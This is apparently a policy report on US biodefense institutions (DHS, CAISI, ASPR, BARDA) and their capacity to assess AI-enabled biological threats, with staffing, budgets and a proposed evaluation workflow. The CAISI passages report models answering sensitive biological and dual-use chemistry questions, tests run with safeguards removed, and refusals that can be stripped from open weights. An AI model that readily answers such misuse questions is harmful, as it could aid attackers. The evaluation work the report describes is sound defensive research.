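Those ten had backgrounds in fields such as machine learning, data science, software engineering and cybersecurity. MeriTalk listed their projects as immigration services, online child sexual exploitation, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. The original plan also mentioned travel security and fentanyl, which were about the closest topics to biodefense. Around the same time, DHS (2024) announced three AI pilot projects in its investigations branch, FEMA and the immigration service. The CWMD Office wrote its report on AI and weapons separately.

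DHS created the corps to help the department use AI. Judging whether an outside model is dangerous is a different job, though the skills overlap. An engineer who can check an immigration chatbot for errors could also run a biology test on a model if a biologist supplied the questions. DHS does not seem to have arranged any such collaboration.

The two officials who had backed the corps soon left. Eric Hysen, the chief information officer and chief AI officer, left in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW (2025) reported that David Larrimore, the chief technology officer who took over the AI work, left in April. Larrimore had led about 150 employees and contractors across both roles. It is unclear whether DHS ever filled the 50 positions or how many corps members remain.

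Members of the AI Corps would have had reason to worry about their jobs. In February 2025 DHS cut 405 employees, including more than 200 at FEMA, more than 130 at CISA and 10 in the Science and Technology Directorate, according to department figures in BizPac Review (2025), a conservative outlet. The FEMA cuts fell on probationary staff, who are usually in their first year and easy to dismiss. Anyone who joined the government through the AI Corps in mid-2024 would probably still have been on probation. Also in February 2025, a member of the administration's cost-cutting team began targeting the CWMD Office's biological detection programme, according to *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of the administration.

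DHS experts who keep their jobs may still be moved to unrelated work. In the autumn of 2025 the department moved hundreds of national security specialists, including cyber staff, into work supporting deportations and said it would dismiss anyone who refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Moves Hundreds of Security Staffers to Immigration Crackdown* (2025). It had already offered early exits to staff in its intelligence office (Bloomberg Government, *Homeland Intelligence Analysts Shown the Door in Trump Overhaul*, 2025). An outside partner that relies on a relationship with one DHS expert could lose it with little warning.

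### Why hiring is hard

Pay is the most familiar obstacle. In 2024 the ordinary federal scale stopped at $191,900, while leading AI companies commonly advertise base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. Hysen (2024) acknowledged to Congress that a federal job might not close the gap. DHS has a special pay system for cybersecurity that follows the market more closely, and it drew nearly 25,000 applications in under three years. The system covers some AI specialists, and DHS can use it to fill jobs at FEMA, which now pays for BioWatch. But a job testing models for biological danger would have to count as cybersecurity, which would be hard to justify.

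Pay can't be the whole explanation, given how many people apply. The US Tech Force, a government-wide programme for early-career engineers, offers $150,000 to $200,000 for two-year posts. The administration started it after pushing almost 20,000 technology workers out of government, and hoped to have 1,000 recruits as early as the end of March 2026. By late May, 10 had started work (Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026)). By mid-November, the programme had about 500 engineers (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)).

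On 2 June, OPM's director, Kupor, told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire immediately (Kupor 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). OPM recruits and assesses Tech Force fellows, but each agency has to appoint, onboard and pay for its own (LawAI, *US Tech Force*). A small biodefense office with a tight budget would struggle to do that. Kupor has since suggested tracks for particular departments (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), and advocates could reasonably ask for one on health security.

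Security clearances take months to get, and a two-year fellow who waits six months for one cannot read the most useful evidence for a quarter of the posting.

Agencies often turn instead to contractors, who can start sooner. But the people who know the models best tend to work for the companies that make them or for those companies' suppliers. The Tech Force borrows managers from about 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and the Justice Department has allowed these managers to keep their deferred pay. This worries ethics experts, and it would be a particularly bad arrangement if a manager were judging a model in which their employer had a stake.

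Less is publicly known about HHS's AI staff than about DHS's, and HHS has no well-known counterpart to the AI Corps. Its Food and Drug Administration has reviewers who decide whether AI medical devices may be sold, so HHS can test a diagnostic algorithm against patient data. CDC's laboratory scientists know the pathogens on the government's lists. But neither group's main job involves finding out what a chatbot would tell an attacker, and HHS has not said how many people at ASPR or CDC could do so. Recruiting them is also hard now. In November 2026, after the department's job cuts, CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, told a health conference that staff morale was at an "all-time low".

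### Who tests models now

Unlike the biodefense offices, CAISI has access to AI models before release. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In May 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, building on earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently remove or reduce safeguards for these tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

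CAISI has published little about biology. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported scores on general science questions but no test of biological misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, was about hacking.

The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. The center asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measured how readily the model answers rather than how useful its answers are. GLM-5.2's weights are also public, so a determined user could remove any refusals it has.

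The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to build the center's newest test, DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions. About 30 models took the test. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as dual-use usually answered it anyway. Scale kept the questions private because a model that has already seen them can score well without having the ability they test. The government chose chemistry, but a Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the company could do the same in any field officials cared about.

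CAISI may have done more work on biology than it has published, and there are good reasons to keep such results private. But it can't have done much on its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee costs $250,000 in total, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers or laboratory trials. Congress gave DHS more than three times CAISI's budget in 2026 for CBRN risk assessment and detection planning.

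The center is also unstable. Its director was gone within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The head of NIST has filled in since. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the center had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that politics or industry pressure will influence the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

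The June 2026 order on early access to AI models sets up a second federal testing process, which covers only cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models need special handling (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). DHS takes part only through CISA, and the order does not mention HHS.

The Energy Department's national laboratories come closest to having everything an evaluation needs in one place, since they have supercomputers, biologists and staff with security clearances. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether AI helps people with real laboratory tasks. DHS can commission work from these laboratories under the Homeland Security Act, so it could buy a biological evaluation of an AI model without hiring staff to run it.

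| What a test needs | CAISI | Energy laboratories | DHS and HHS biodefense offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | Yes, on a small budget | Yes | Few known |
| Experts on dangerous agents | Unclear | Yes | Yes, especially at NBACC and CDC |
| Computing power | Rented | Supercomputers | Little of their own |
| Unreleased models | Yes, by agreement | Through CAISI or their own agreements | Mainly through CAISI |
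| Trials of uplift | None published | One announced | None known |

### Lending knowledge instead of building a team

The table suggests a trade. CAISI has models and engineers, and the biodefense offices know what an attacker would find difficult. They could work together as follows:

1. Cleared biologists from DHS and HHS write questions about the steps where real weapons programmes got stuck.
2. CAISI's engineers run the questions on an unreleased model with its safeguards off.
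3. The biologists mark the answers without knowing which model, or which human expert, wrote them.
4. The company learns which kinds of answer were dangerous but never sees the questions.

Five biologists could probably write and mark a useful first set in a month. That is about 100 days of staff time, far less than a permanent team would need. NBACC could help with marking and check a few of the claims in its laboratory.

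CAISI already convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who can take part in evaluations and comment on them. When it began in November 2024, its members included DHS, NIH and ten Department of Energy laboratories. NIST's 2026 announcement does not list its current members. Anyone approaching a biodefense office could start by asking whether it has a representative on the taskforce and whether that person is a biologist.

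NBACC might also serve as an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the same agency sets the standard for hacking tests and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise could catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors because they do not depend on money from AI developers. The four centers it names specialise in computing and defence. NBACC has the same legal status and could assess models for biological risk, as those centers would for hacking, if it borrowed the engineers.

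### Is it enough to be an informed customer?

There is a good case that biodefense offices should not test models. AI engineers are scarce, and three of them at FEMA would soon fall behind colleagues elsewhere who see every new model. Companies are also right to limit how many agencies get access to an unreleased model, since each additional agency increases the risk of a leak. On this view, ASPR can use CAISI's conclusions to decide whether to change its plans for vaccines and drugs.

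But a customer without expertise can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods and baselines and report results differently, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. An official who didn't know the field could easily read the GLM-5.2 result as proof that the model gives better advice on weapons, or a trial with too few participants as proof that a model is safe.

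DHS made a similar mistake as a customer when it approved the Gen-3 upgrade to BioWatch without properly comparing the alternatives.

The reply is the stronger argument, but it doesn't require a large team. Two people in each department, one from machine learning and one from biology, could ask most of the questions that matter, including whether the safeguards were off, whether the model had been trained on the test, whom the testers compared it with, and how large an effect they could have missed. At $250,000 each, the two DHS staff would cost about 1.5% of the department's budget line for CBRN risk assessment and detection planning.

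The departments could borrow such staff instead of hiring them permanently. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and many nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more, and can keep paying some or all of their salary. AI companies can't do this because the Act excludes for-profit businesses. A university biosecurity center that wants influence in DHS or HHS may gain more by lending a good biologist than by publishing another report.

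## How well has the HHS preparedness office performed, and how stable is it?

ASPR has far more money than the DHS biodefense offices. Its $3.69 billion for fiscal 2026 is almost ten times what Congress provided for the dispersed work of the CWMD Office. An expert on loan could do a lot of good there if ASPR can act on advice and still exists in its present form when the loan ends.

Congress gave the HHS preparedness office (ASPR) its present role in 2006, through the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) traces the law to the 2005 hurricanes and fears of a bird flu pandemic. ASPR keeps the Strategic National Stockpile of drugs, vaccines and equipment. It also runs the National Disaster Medical System, which sends doctors, veterinarians and mortuary workers to places whose own services can't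 cope. It pays for late-stage development of medical countermeasures through BARDA, and coordinates the health side of the federal response to disasters.

Coordination is the hardest of these jobs because ASPR has the least power to do it. The head of ASPR is the HHS secretary's main adviser on emergencies but can't order CDC to release a test or FDA to approve a drug. State and local governments lead the response in their own areas, and federal agencies generally help when an emergency overwhelms those governments or spreads across many jurisdictions.

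### From staff office to operating division

In July 2022, Xavier Becerra, then the HHS secretary, raised ASPR from a staff division in his office to an operating division, the same rank as CDC, FDA and NIH. Dawn O'Connell, who led ASPR, told staff that the change would let them hire and sign contracts more easily and respond to emergencies faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ASPR had relied on the Pentagon's contracting officers for much of its vaccine buying. An operating division can build up its own personnel and purchasing offices instead of depending on services shared with the rest of the secretary's staff.

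The promotion gave ASPR no new power over CDC or FDA. Becerra also made the change without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could try to reverse it. The law establishes the post of assistant secretary but does not set the rank of the organisation beneath it.

Some of the gains have proved limited. ASPR had set up the HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element to take over vaccine logistics from the Pentagon. In ASPR's operating plan, the unit's separate funding falls from $15 million in 2025 to nothing in 2026, although parts of the unit survive elsewhere in ASPR. Hiring is still slow enough that ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) asks Congress to consider direct-hire authority for the agency's disaster medical teams.

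### Three emergencies

When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirator masks that HHS thought it might need in a year of severe pandemic. Officials had sent out about 85 million during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. ASPR took over the stockpile from CDC only in October 2018, so the two agencies share the blame with Congress, which had not paid for a full restocking.

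ASPR played a clearer part in another early failure. In early 2020, HHS brought home more than a thousand Americans from China and elsewhere and quarantined many of them. ASPR existed to prevent confusion over who was in charge, but GAO found in 2021 that ASPR, CDC and a third HHS agency had disagreed about exactly that, which put evacuees and staff at risk.

Other agencies were responsible for some of the worst mistakes of those months. CDC sent laboratories a faulty test, and FDA took until the end of February 2020 to let other laboratories use their own tests without waiting for its review. The White House gave the lead to the vice president and within about three weeks handed much of the operation to FEMA. ASPR also deserves some credit for the COVID-19 vaccines, which BARDA and the Pentagon helped companies develop and make in record time.

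Mpox should have been easier, because the government had already paid for a vaccine that worked against it. But HHS didn't have enough doses ready, and ASPR was responsible for most of that failure. When the outbreak reached the United States in May 2022, the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses. HHS had let most of an earlier supply of some 20 million expire. It owned enough bulk vaccine for millions more doses, but that vaccine was in Denmark, and officials were slow to ask the manufacturer to put it into vials.

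FDA, CDC and the White House also delayed the response. About 786,000 finished vaccine doses sat in Denmark until FDA cleared the factory in late July. Doctors who wanted to prescribe the antiviral drug tecovirimat had to complete long CDC forms, and the White House did not name a coordinator until August. More than 30,000 Americans caught the disease. ASPR's promotion came in the middle of the outbreak, too late to have helped or hurt the response much.

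The H5N1 bird flu outbreak in dairy cattle, which officials confirmed in March 2024, was a much easier test. The virus infected about 70 people in the United States over the next year or so, with no known spread between people. ASPR's *Stand Ready. Move Fast. Save Lives* reports that the agency sent out antiviral drugs and protective equipment in 2025. The agency had also arranged for about 10 million doses of vaccine, enough to give 5 million people two doses each. That would have covered farm workers but only about 1.5% of the population. The most obvious delay was on farms, which the Agriculture Department oversees. The department did not order national milk testing until December 2024, more than eight months after the first infected herds.

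ASPR's own performance figures are less informative than these cases. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, ASPR reports that the stockpile met or exceeded all its targets. The targets it mentions cover whether the inventory is accurate, how well staff respond when called in, and whether the people who use the stockpile have been trained. A stockpile with 2,400 doses of mpox vaccine could meet all of them, because they don't measure whether it holds enough doses.

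### On the high-risk list

In January 2022, six months before ASPR's promotion, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its high-risk list. The list covers parts of the government that GAO considers especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or in need of major reform. For more than a decade, GAO had criticized HHS for problems including unclear roles, incomplete data and confusing messages to the public. GAO had made 115 recommendations since 2007, and 72 were still open.

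The GAO listing covers all of HHS, so it is partly a criticism of CDC and FDA. But the complaint about unclear roles applies most to ASPR, because it is the coordinator. HHS was still on the list at the last full update, in February 2025, and the next is due in early 2027.

GAO found in April 2024 that several problems from earlier emergencies had recurred during the mpox outbreak. It recommended that HHS set up a department-wide programme to review each emergency and fix what went wrong, since agencies that review only their own work can miss coordination failures. In its current strategic plan, ASPR promises to standardise such reviews across its regions and share them with states and companies. This is useful but narrower than GAO's recommendation because it does not cover CDC or FDA.

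### The fight over moving ASPR into CDC

In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a reorganisation of HHS that would put ASPR under CDC. Two months later, the president's budget instead proposed abolishing some of ASPR's programmes and dividing others between CDC and a new assistant secretary "for a Healthy Future".

HHS argued that the move would strengthen CDC's core mission of protecting Americans from infectious disease, and that the reorganisation as a whole would save $1.8 billion a year. Combining the two agencies has some merit. CDC tracks outbreaks and pays state health departments to prepare for them, while ASPR supplies the vaccines and drugs, and the gap between the two caused problems in 2020 and 2022. CDC has also run the stockpile before, including on 11 September 2001, when supplies reached New York within seven hours.

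O'Connell, who had left ASPR by then, told NOTUS (*A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*) that the secretary was giving up a "Swiss Army knife" without knowing it. Much of ASPR's work has nothing to do with infectious disease. Its teams help when a hurricane closes hospitals and help families recover remains after fires and plane crashes. CDC leaders managing outbreaks might neglect that work.

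O'Connell's side has the stronger argument, though neither arrangement solves the problem GAO identified. A merger would put two of the main agencies under one director but leave out FDA and NIH, and it would move ASPR's head one step further from the only person who can settle disputes among these agencies. It would also have tied ASPR to an agency that was losing staff and morale.

Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the reorganisation in May 2025. They argued that HHS could not dismantle programmes that Congress had created and funded, while HHS said it could manage its own workforce and structure. On 1 July, a federal judge in Rhode Island issued a preliminary injunction against much of the reorganisation. The order protected CDC, which ASPR was supposed to join. A preliminary injunction applies only while a case continues, so it did not settle whether a secretary may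 move ASPR.

The Senate ignored the HHS reorganisation in its fiscal 2026 health bill, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Senate advances HHS funding bill that rejects Trump’s proposed cuts*. A spokesperson for Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the appropriations committee, said HHS had never submitted the formal plan it needed to create another of Kennedy's proposed agencies. ASPR is still a separate operating division, and the administration's fiscal 2027 request gives it its own budget.

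Its leadership is less settled. ASPR appears to have had no Senate-confirmed head since O'Connell left in January 2025. John Knox signed the 2027 request as principal deputy assistant secretary and acting head, but by October 2026 Sean Kaufman held the deputy's post, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026). A partner who had worked with Knox that spring would have had to build a new relationship with Kaufman.

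### The budget

The table compares ASPR's fiscal 2026 operating plan with the fiscal 2027 request, in millions of dollars. The figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

| Budget line | What it mainly pays for | 2026 plan | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Late-stage development of countermeasures | 1,050.0 | 654.4 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing, replacing and delivering supplies | 1,000.0 | 938.2 |
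| Project BioShield | Buying countermeasures | 850.0 | 725.0 |
| Pandemic Influenza | Preparing for flu pandemics | 308.0 | 308.0 |
| Health Care Readiness and Recovery | Grants to prepare hospitals | 307.1 | 29.8 |
| National Disaster Medical System | Deployable medical teams | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Operations | Running costs | 34.4 | Merged |
| Preparedness and Emergency Operations | Emergency planning and support for major events | 31.2 | Merged |
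| Policy and Planning | Policy staff | 14.9 | Merged |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | In 2027, a reserve of drug ingredients | 10.0 | 327.0 |
| Medical Reserve Corps | Local volunteers | 6.2 | 0 |
| Preparedness and Response Innovation | Small innovation projects | 4.0 | 0 |
| Program Management and Operations | Salaries and central costs | New line | 289.8 |
| **Total** | | **3,692.6** | **3,337.1** |

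The request is $355.5 million lower, a cut of almost 10%, but some of the changes only move money between budget lines. BARDA appears to lose $396 million. About $105 million of that is for salaries, which would move to the new management line, so the real cut is about $290 million, or 31%. The stockpile's apparent cut is entirely due to the same kind of transfer.

The total also obscures the administration's proposal to cut the rest of ASPR by about $680 million, or 18%, on a like-for-like basis, while the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line grows more than thirtyfold. Nearly all of that growth would fund a reserve of active ingredients for important medicines, meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The reserve could help after an attack if doctors needed one of those medicines, but it would not help against an agent for which no drug exists.

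The budget request would end the Medical Reserve Corps' $6.2 million in funding, or about $23 per volunteer. This is one of the smallest cuts and among the hardest to defend. In its September post, ASPR praised the Corps, whose 268,000 volunteers train before emergencies so that communities know who can help.

Congress has mostly protected ASPR's funding so far. The 2026 budget request also proposed ending the volunteer corps and the hospital grants, but Congress kept both and gave ASPR $58 million more than in 2025. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $3.648 billion for ASPR for 2027, $44 million below the 2026 level, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026) from NACCHO, which represents local health departments. The bill would raise spending on BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile.

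But the House committee, citing limited funds, would cut funding for hospital preparedness by $237 million and end the main grants to states for that work. The administration also wants to end these grants because it thinks states should take more responsibility for their own preparedness. The grants are therefore at greater risk than the other programmes. This is a serious concern for biodefense because hospitals would have to treat the victims of an attack, whatever agent was used.

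The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the health bill on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The two chambers still had to agree on a final law.

### What lapsed in 2023

Many provisions of PAHPA expired in September 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. But most of these only authorized spending on particular programmes, and Congress kept funding several of those programmes, including the hospital grants. HHS can still declare a public health emergency under a power that dates in some form from 1983, and ASPR kept its stockpile and BARDA.

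A smaller group of powers does expire on a fixed date. One lets states temporarily reassign some health workers during an emergency. Others maintain advisory committees on children, older people and people with disabilities. BARDA's power to withhold certain research from public-records requests also expires. It covers findings that reveal unknown weaknesses in the country's medical defences, so it would matter to an AI company that discovered one while working with BARDA.

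In March 2025, Congress extended seven expiring provisions to 30 September 2025. In October 2026, ASPR was recruiting members for its advisory committee on children and disasters, which suggests HHS considers at least that committee still authorized. Anyone relying on one of the other powers would need to check its current end date.

The renewal failed because of a dispute that had little to do with biodefense. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wanted to give FDA more authority over drug shortages, and Republicans thought this was outside the bill's scope. Axios (2023) reported that Representative Anna Eshoo, the Democrats' lead on the bill, also complained that it provided too little for pandemic preparedness. Committees in both chambers passed their own versions. A compromise got into a draft spending bill in December 2024, but Congress dropped it from the final text.

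On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new bill to renew the programmes. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the lapse as a source of uncertainty for health agencies and the companies that make countermeasures. That is plausible, because a company deciding whether to spend ten years developing a drug would want its only likely customer to have a settled legal basis.

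However, the bill was introduced only 40 days before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, which would give people who want the law to cover AI-enabled biological risk a chance to propose wording before the next version appears.

### AI in the strategic plan

ASPR released its strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2029 on 9 January 2026, according to AABB's *ASPR Releases 2026-29 Strategic Plan* (2026). The plan has five goals and discusses AI only under the last, which concerns emerging threats. ASPR lists "limited integration of digital health and AI" among the obstacles to protecting public health, and promises to adopt AI "where proven effective" to assess threats and care for patients. The plan does not mention that AI could also help someone create a threat.

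ASPR already uses AI in its emPOWER programme, which combines AI with federal health data to help local officials plan for more than 4.5 million people at particular risk in a disaster. ASPR has also invested in drug manufacturing that uses machine learning.

The strategic plan's omission of AI may not mean that ASPR considered the risk and judged it small. The plan is about ten pages long and discusses threats in broad categories, and it has no goal or objective devoted to anthrax or flu either. But ASPR's leaders had good reason to include AI, because the CWMD Office had reported on the danger in 2024 and the administration's own AI Action Plan had warned of it six months before the strategic plan came out.

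ASPR's staff could still work on AI-enabled threats under the plan as written. One objective is to assess new and emerging threats regularly so that spending on countermeasures reflects the risks. Another is to improve the safety and security of life sciences research, which would fit ASPR's existing guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders. But the plan does not require managers to spend time or money on AI-enabled threats when other work is more urgent.

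This would be fairly easy to change. ASPR says it will add new actions to the plan as issues emerge, and it intends to use the updates when it prepares future budgets. A sentence about AI under the objective on emerging threats would give staff a reason to ask for money.

The National Biodefense Science Board, which advises ASPR and the secretary, could recommend such a change. Its 13 members consider how advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering affect the country's preparedness. They come from fields such as medicine, public health and the drug industry, and ASPR's description of the board does not mention anyone from AI. HHS took applications for new members until 22 November 2026. People who missed the deadline can still raise the subject at the board's public meetings.

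## What can BARDA fund against AI-enabled biological threats?

BARDA can pay for the vaccines, drugs and tests that people would need after an AI-enabled attack, and for AI tools that help develop them. Its job is to support medical products, so it is unlikely to fund work to test AI models or build safeguards for them.

BARDA exists because companies seldom develop medical countermeasures against biological threats without help. Hardly anyone buys a drug for inhaled anthrax in an ordinary year, and the one large customer, the US government, may place a big order and then nothing for years. NIH pays for laboratory research and some early trials. BARDA then takes over the most promising candidates and supports larger trials, the move to factory production and the application to FDA. Drug developers call this stretch the "valley of death" because good candidates often run out of money there.

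By March 2026, BARDA-supported products had received 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). That count includes diagnostic tests and new uses for existing products as well as new drugs and vaccines.

### How BARDA pays

BARDA usually funds products through contracts that pay out in stages. In 2023 it gave ModeX Therapeutics a contract worth up to $168 million for antibodies against viruses. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that $59 million came at the start and the other $109 million depended on milestones. If a product fails early, as most do, the government loses only the initial funding.

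BARDA can also use *other transactions*, agreements that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. It makes them through consortia whose members have signed up in advance, so it can start projects faster. One consortium, the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle, develops products. BARDA used it in June 2024 to award up to $500 million for trials of COVID-19 vaccines taken as a nasal spray or a pill, according to MLO's *BARDA awards up to $500 million in Project NextGen funding* (2024). Ginkgo Bioworks received $22.2 million through a second consortium, which works on manufacturing, to make antibodies against Ebola and related viruses more cheaply in the United States, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Ginkgo Bioworks to develop antibody manufacturing innovations under BARDA project* (2025).

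A third tool is venture investment. BARDA invests public money in young companies through a nonprofit, the Global Health Investment Corporation. GovConWire reported that HHS allocated $100 million to the nonprofit in 2023. This approach suits a firm with a civilian market, such as the maker of a test that hospitals would buy anyway, but it would do little for a botulism antitoxin.

Start-ups can also get advice and smaller sums from BARDA's five accelerator hubs, which supported more than 60 companies in 2025. A developer unsure which route fits can start with Tech Watch, which ASPR describes as a single point of entry to the government's funders.

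Project BioShield pays for late-stage development and the first purchases, which gives companies some assurance that they will have a buyer for the finished product. Since 2007, BARDA has used it to invest in 39 products. Companies have delivered 27 of these to the national stockpile or hold them in reserve for the government.

BARDA cannot spend BioShield money through other transaction agreements, and can spend it only on threats that DHS has formally determined to be material threats to the country. There are 17 of these, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. BioShield could buy a drug for use after an AI-assisted anthrax attack, but not one for a new virus that DHS has never assessed. Anyone who wants BioShield to cover an engineered agent must first persuade DHS to determine that the agent is a material threat.

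### One vaccine's route to the stockpile

Cyfendus, a newer anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions, shows how long the process takes:

1. *September 2016.* BARDA signs a contract worth up to about $1.6 billion. About $200 million of that covers development and the first 2 million doses.
2. *July 2019.* BARDA takes up an option worth about $261 million for another 10 million doses. The vaccine has no licence yet, but the government could use it in an emergency.
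3. *July 2023.* FDA licenses the vaccine for adults who may have been exposed to anthrax.
4. *Fiscal 2026.* The stockpile is due to take over the purchases from BioShield.

The vaccine took seven years to go from contract to licence, and its handover was planned for ten years after the contract, even though scientists have studied the bacterium it targets since the nineteenth century.

ASPR warns that after the handover from BioShield, products with no commercial market may disappear if the stockpile can't afford to keep buying them, which would waste what BARDA spent on developing them. In 2025 BioShield provided $50 million for anthrax vaccines and the stockpile's own budget provided another $30 million. ASPR projects that the BioShield money will then stop and the stockpile's share will stay at $30 million a year. Up to ten other products are due to move from BioShield to stockpile funding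 by 2029.

### What AI has contributed

BARDA funds *host-response* diagnostics, which look for the body's reaction to an infection instead of the germ itself, and could help doctors judge how ill someone is even if nobody has identified the agent. ASPR's *Ushering in a New Era in Ambulatory Care* describes the clearest result, a blood test from Ad Astra Diagnostics called QScout RLD. A portable analyser takes digital images of a small blood sample, and AI software examines the shape of the cells and gives a result in under three minutes.

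FDA cleared the test in late 2023. The company is still developing a version to help detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Detecting sepsis would be the most important use after an attack. ASPR gives no accuracy figures for either version. A test of this kind also can't show whether an infection came from an attack.

BARDA's other AI work is at an earlier stage:

- *Antibodies for test kits.* In a request to its members, the RRPV sought teams that could combine computer design with laboratory work to go from a threat's genetic sequence to a manufactured antibody within weeks. This is a goal and not yet a result. It is a sensible place to start, though, because the antibodies would go into diagnostic tests and not into patients, so they would not need safety trials in people.
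- *Drugs for Ebola and its relatives.* In BARDA's *AI-Enabled Discovery of Broad-Spectrum Small-Molecule Inhibitors for Filoviruses*, the agency asked companies in 2026 how AI could help to find and test such drugs. It promised no awards.
- *New uses for existing drugs.* BARDA plans to use AI, together with small devices that imitate human tissue, to search for treatments for chemical injuries, radiation and viral infections. ASPR reports no finds so far.

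Other agencies are funding more ambitious design work. In an NIH-supported network, researchers at the University of Washington are using machine learning to design vaccines and antibodies against several families of virus, according to UW Medicine's *AI enlisted to design vaccines against pandemic threats*. The project's leader, Neil King, had already helped design a COVID-19 vaccine by computer, and South Korea approved it in 2022. ARPA-H, an HHS agency for high-risk research, is paying for AI-generated antibodies, but its *AI-Enabled Generation of Antigen-Specific Antibodies* lists cancer and autoimmune disease as the first targets. BARDA could later take on the results of either project if they reach the stage of development it funds.

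### What AI does not shorten

If a product takes ten years to develop, two of them for discovery, and AI cuts discovery to two months, development still takes more than eight years. Even in an emergency, design is seldom the slowest step. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials, manufacturing and review took another eleven months.

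Trials are slow partly because they depend on outbreaks. Ethiopia confirmed its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 14 November 2025. A trial of an experimental vaccine that BARDA had already supported began on 8 December. Staff vaccinated 527 people, but no more cases appeared and the trial ended. It produced data on safety and immune response, but could not show whether the vaccine prevents disease. If human trials are impossible or unethical, FDA can accept evidence from animals, but researchers must find an animal that falls ill in a similar way and run the experiments in high-containment labs.

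Manufacturing takes time because factories have to grow cells, purify the product and check each batch. ASPR estimates that US manufacturers could produce 660 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within six months of receiving a suitable virus strain. HHS wants to get the first finished doses out within 12 weeks of declaring a pandemic. AI may help improve yields or plan a trial, but it can't make a vaccine's long-term side effects appear sooner, and FDA can't review data before they are collected.

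### Should defence get a head start?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that if people can't stop dangerous technologies, they should try to develop protective ones first. This idea, now called *differential technology development*, is appealing here because general-purpose AI models will probably keep getting better at biology, even if nobody wants them to help attackers. An attacker needs only one agent that works, so a defender who makes a separate drug for each agent will always be behind. Defences that work against many agents would reduce the attacker's advantage.

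One of the two main objections is that some defensive research also helps attackers. For instance, learning which mutations let a virus escape an antibody helps both the people improving the antibody and the people trying to defeat it. The other objection is that defence may be too slow, since AI companies release new models every few months and BARDA's products take years. Both objections are much stronger for some defences than for others.

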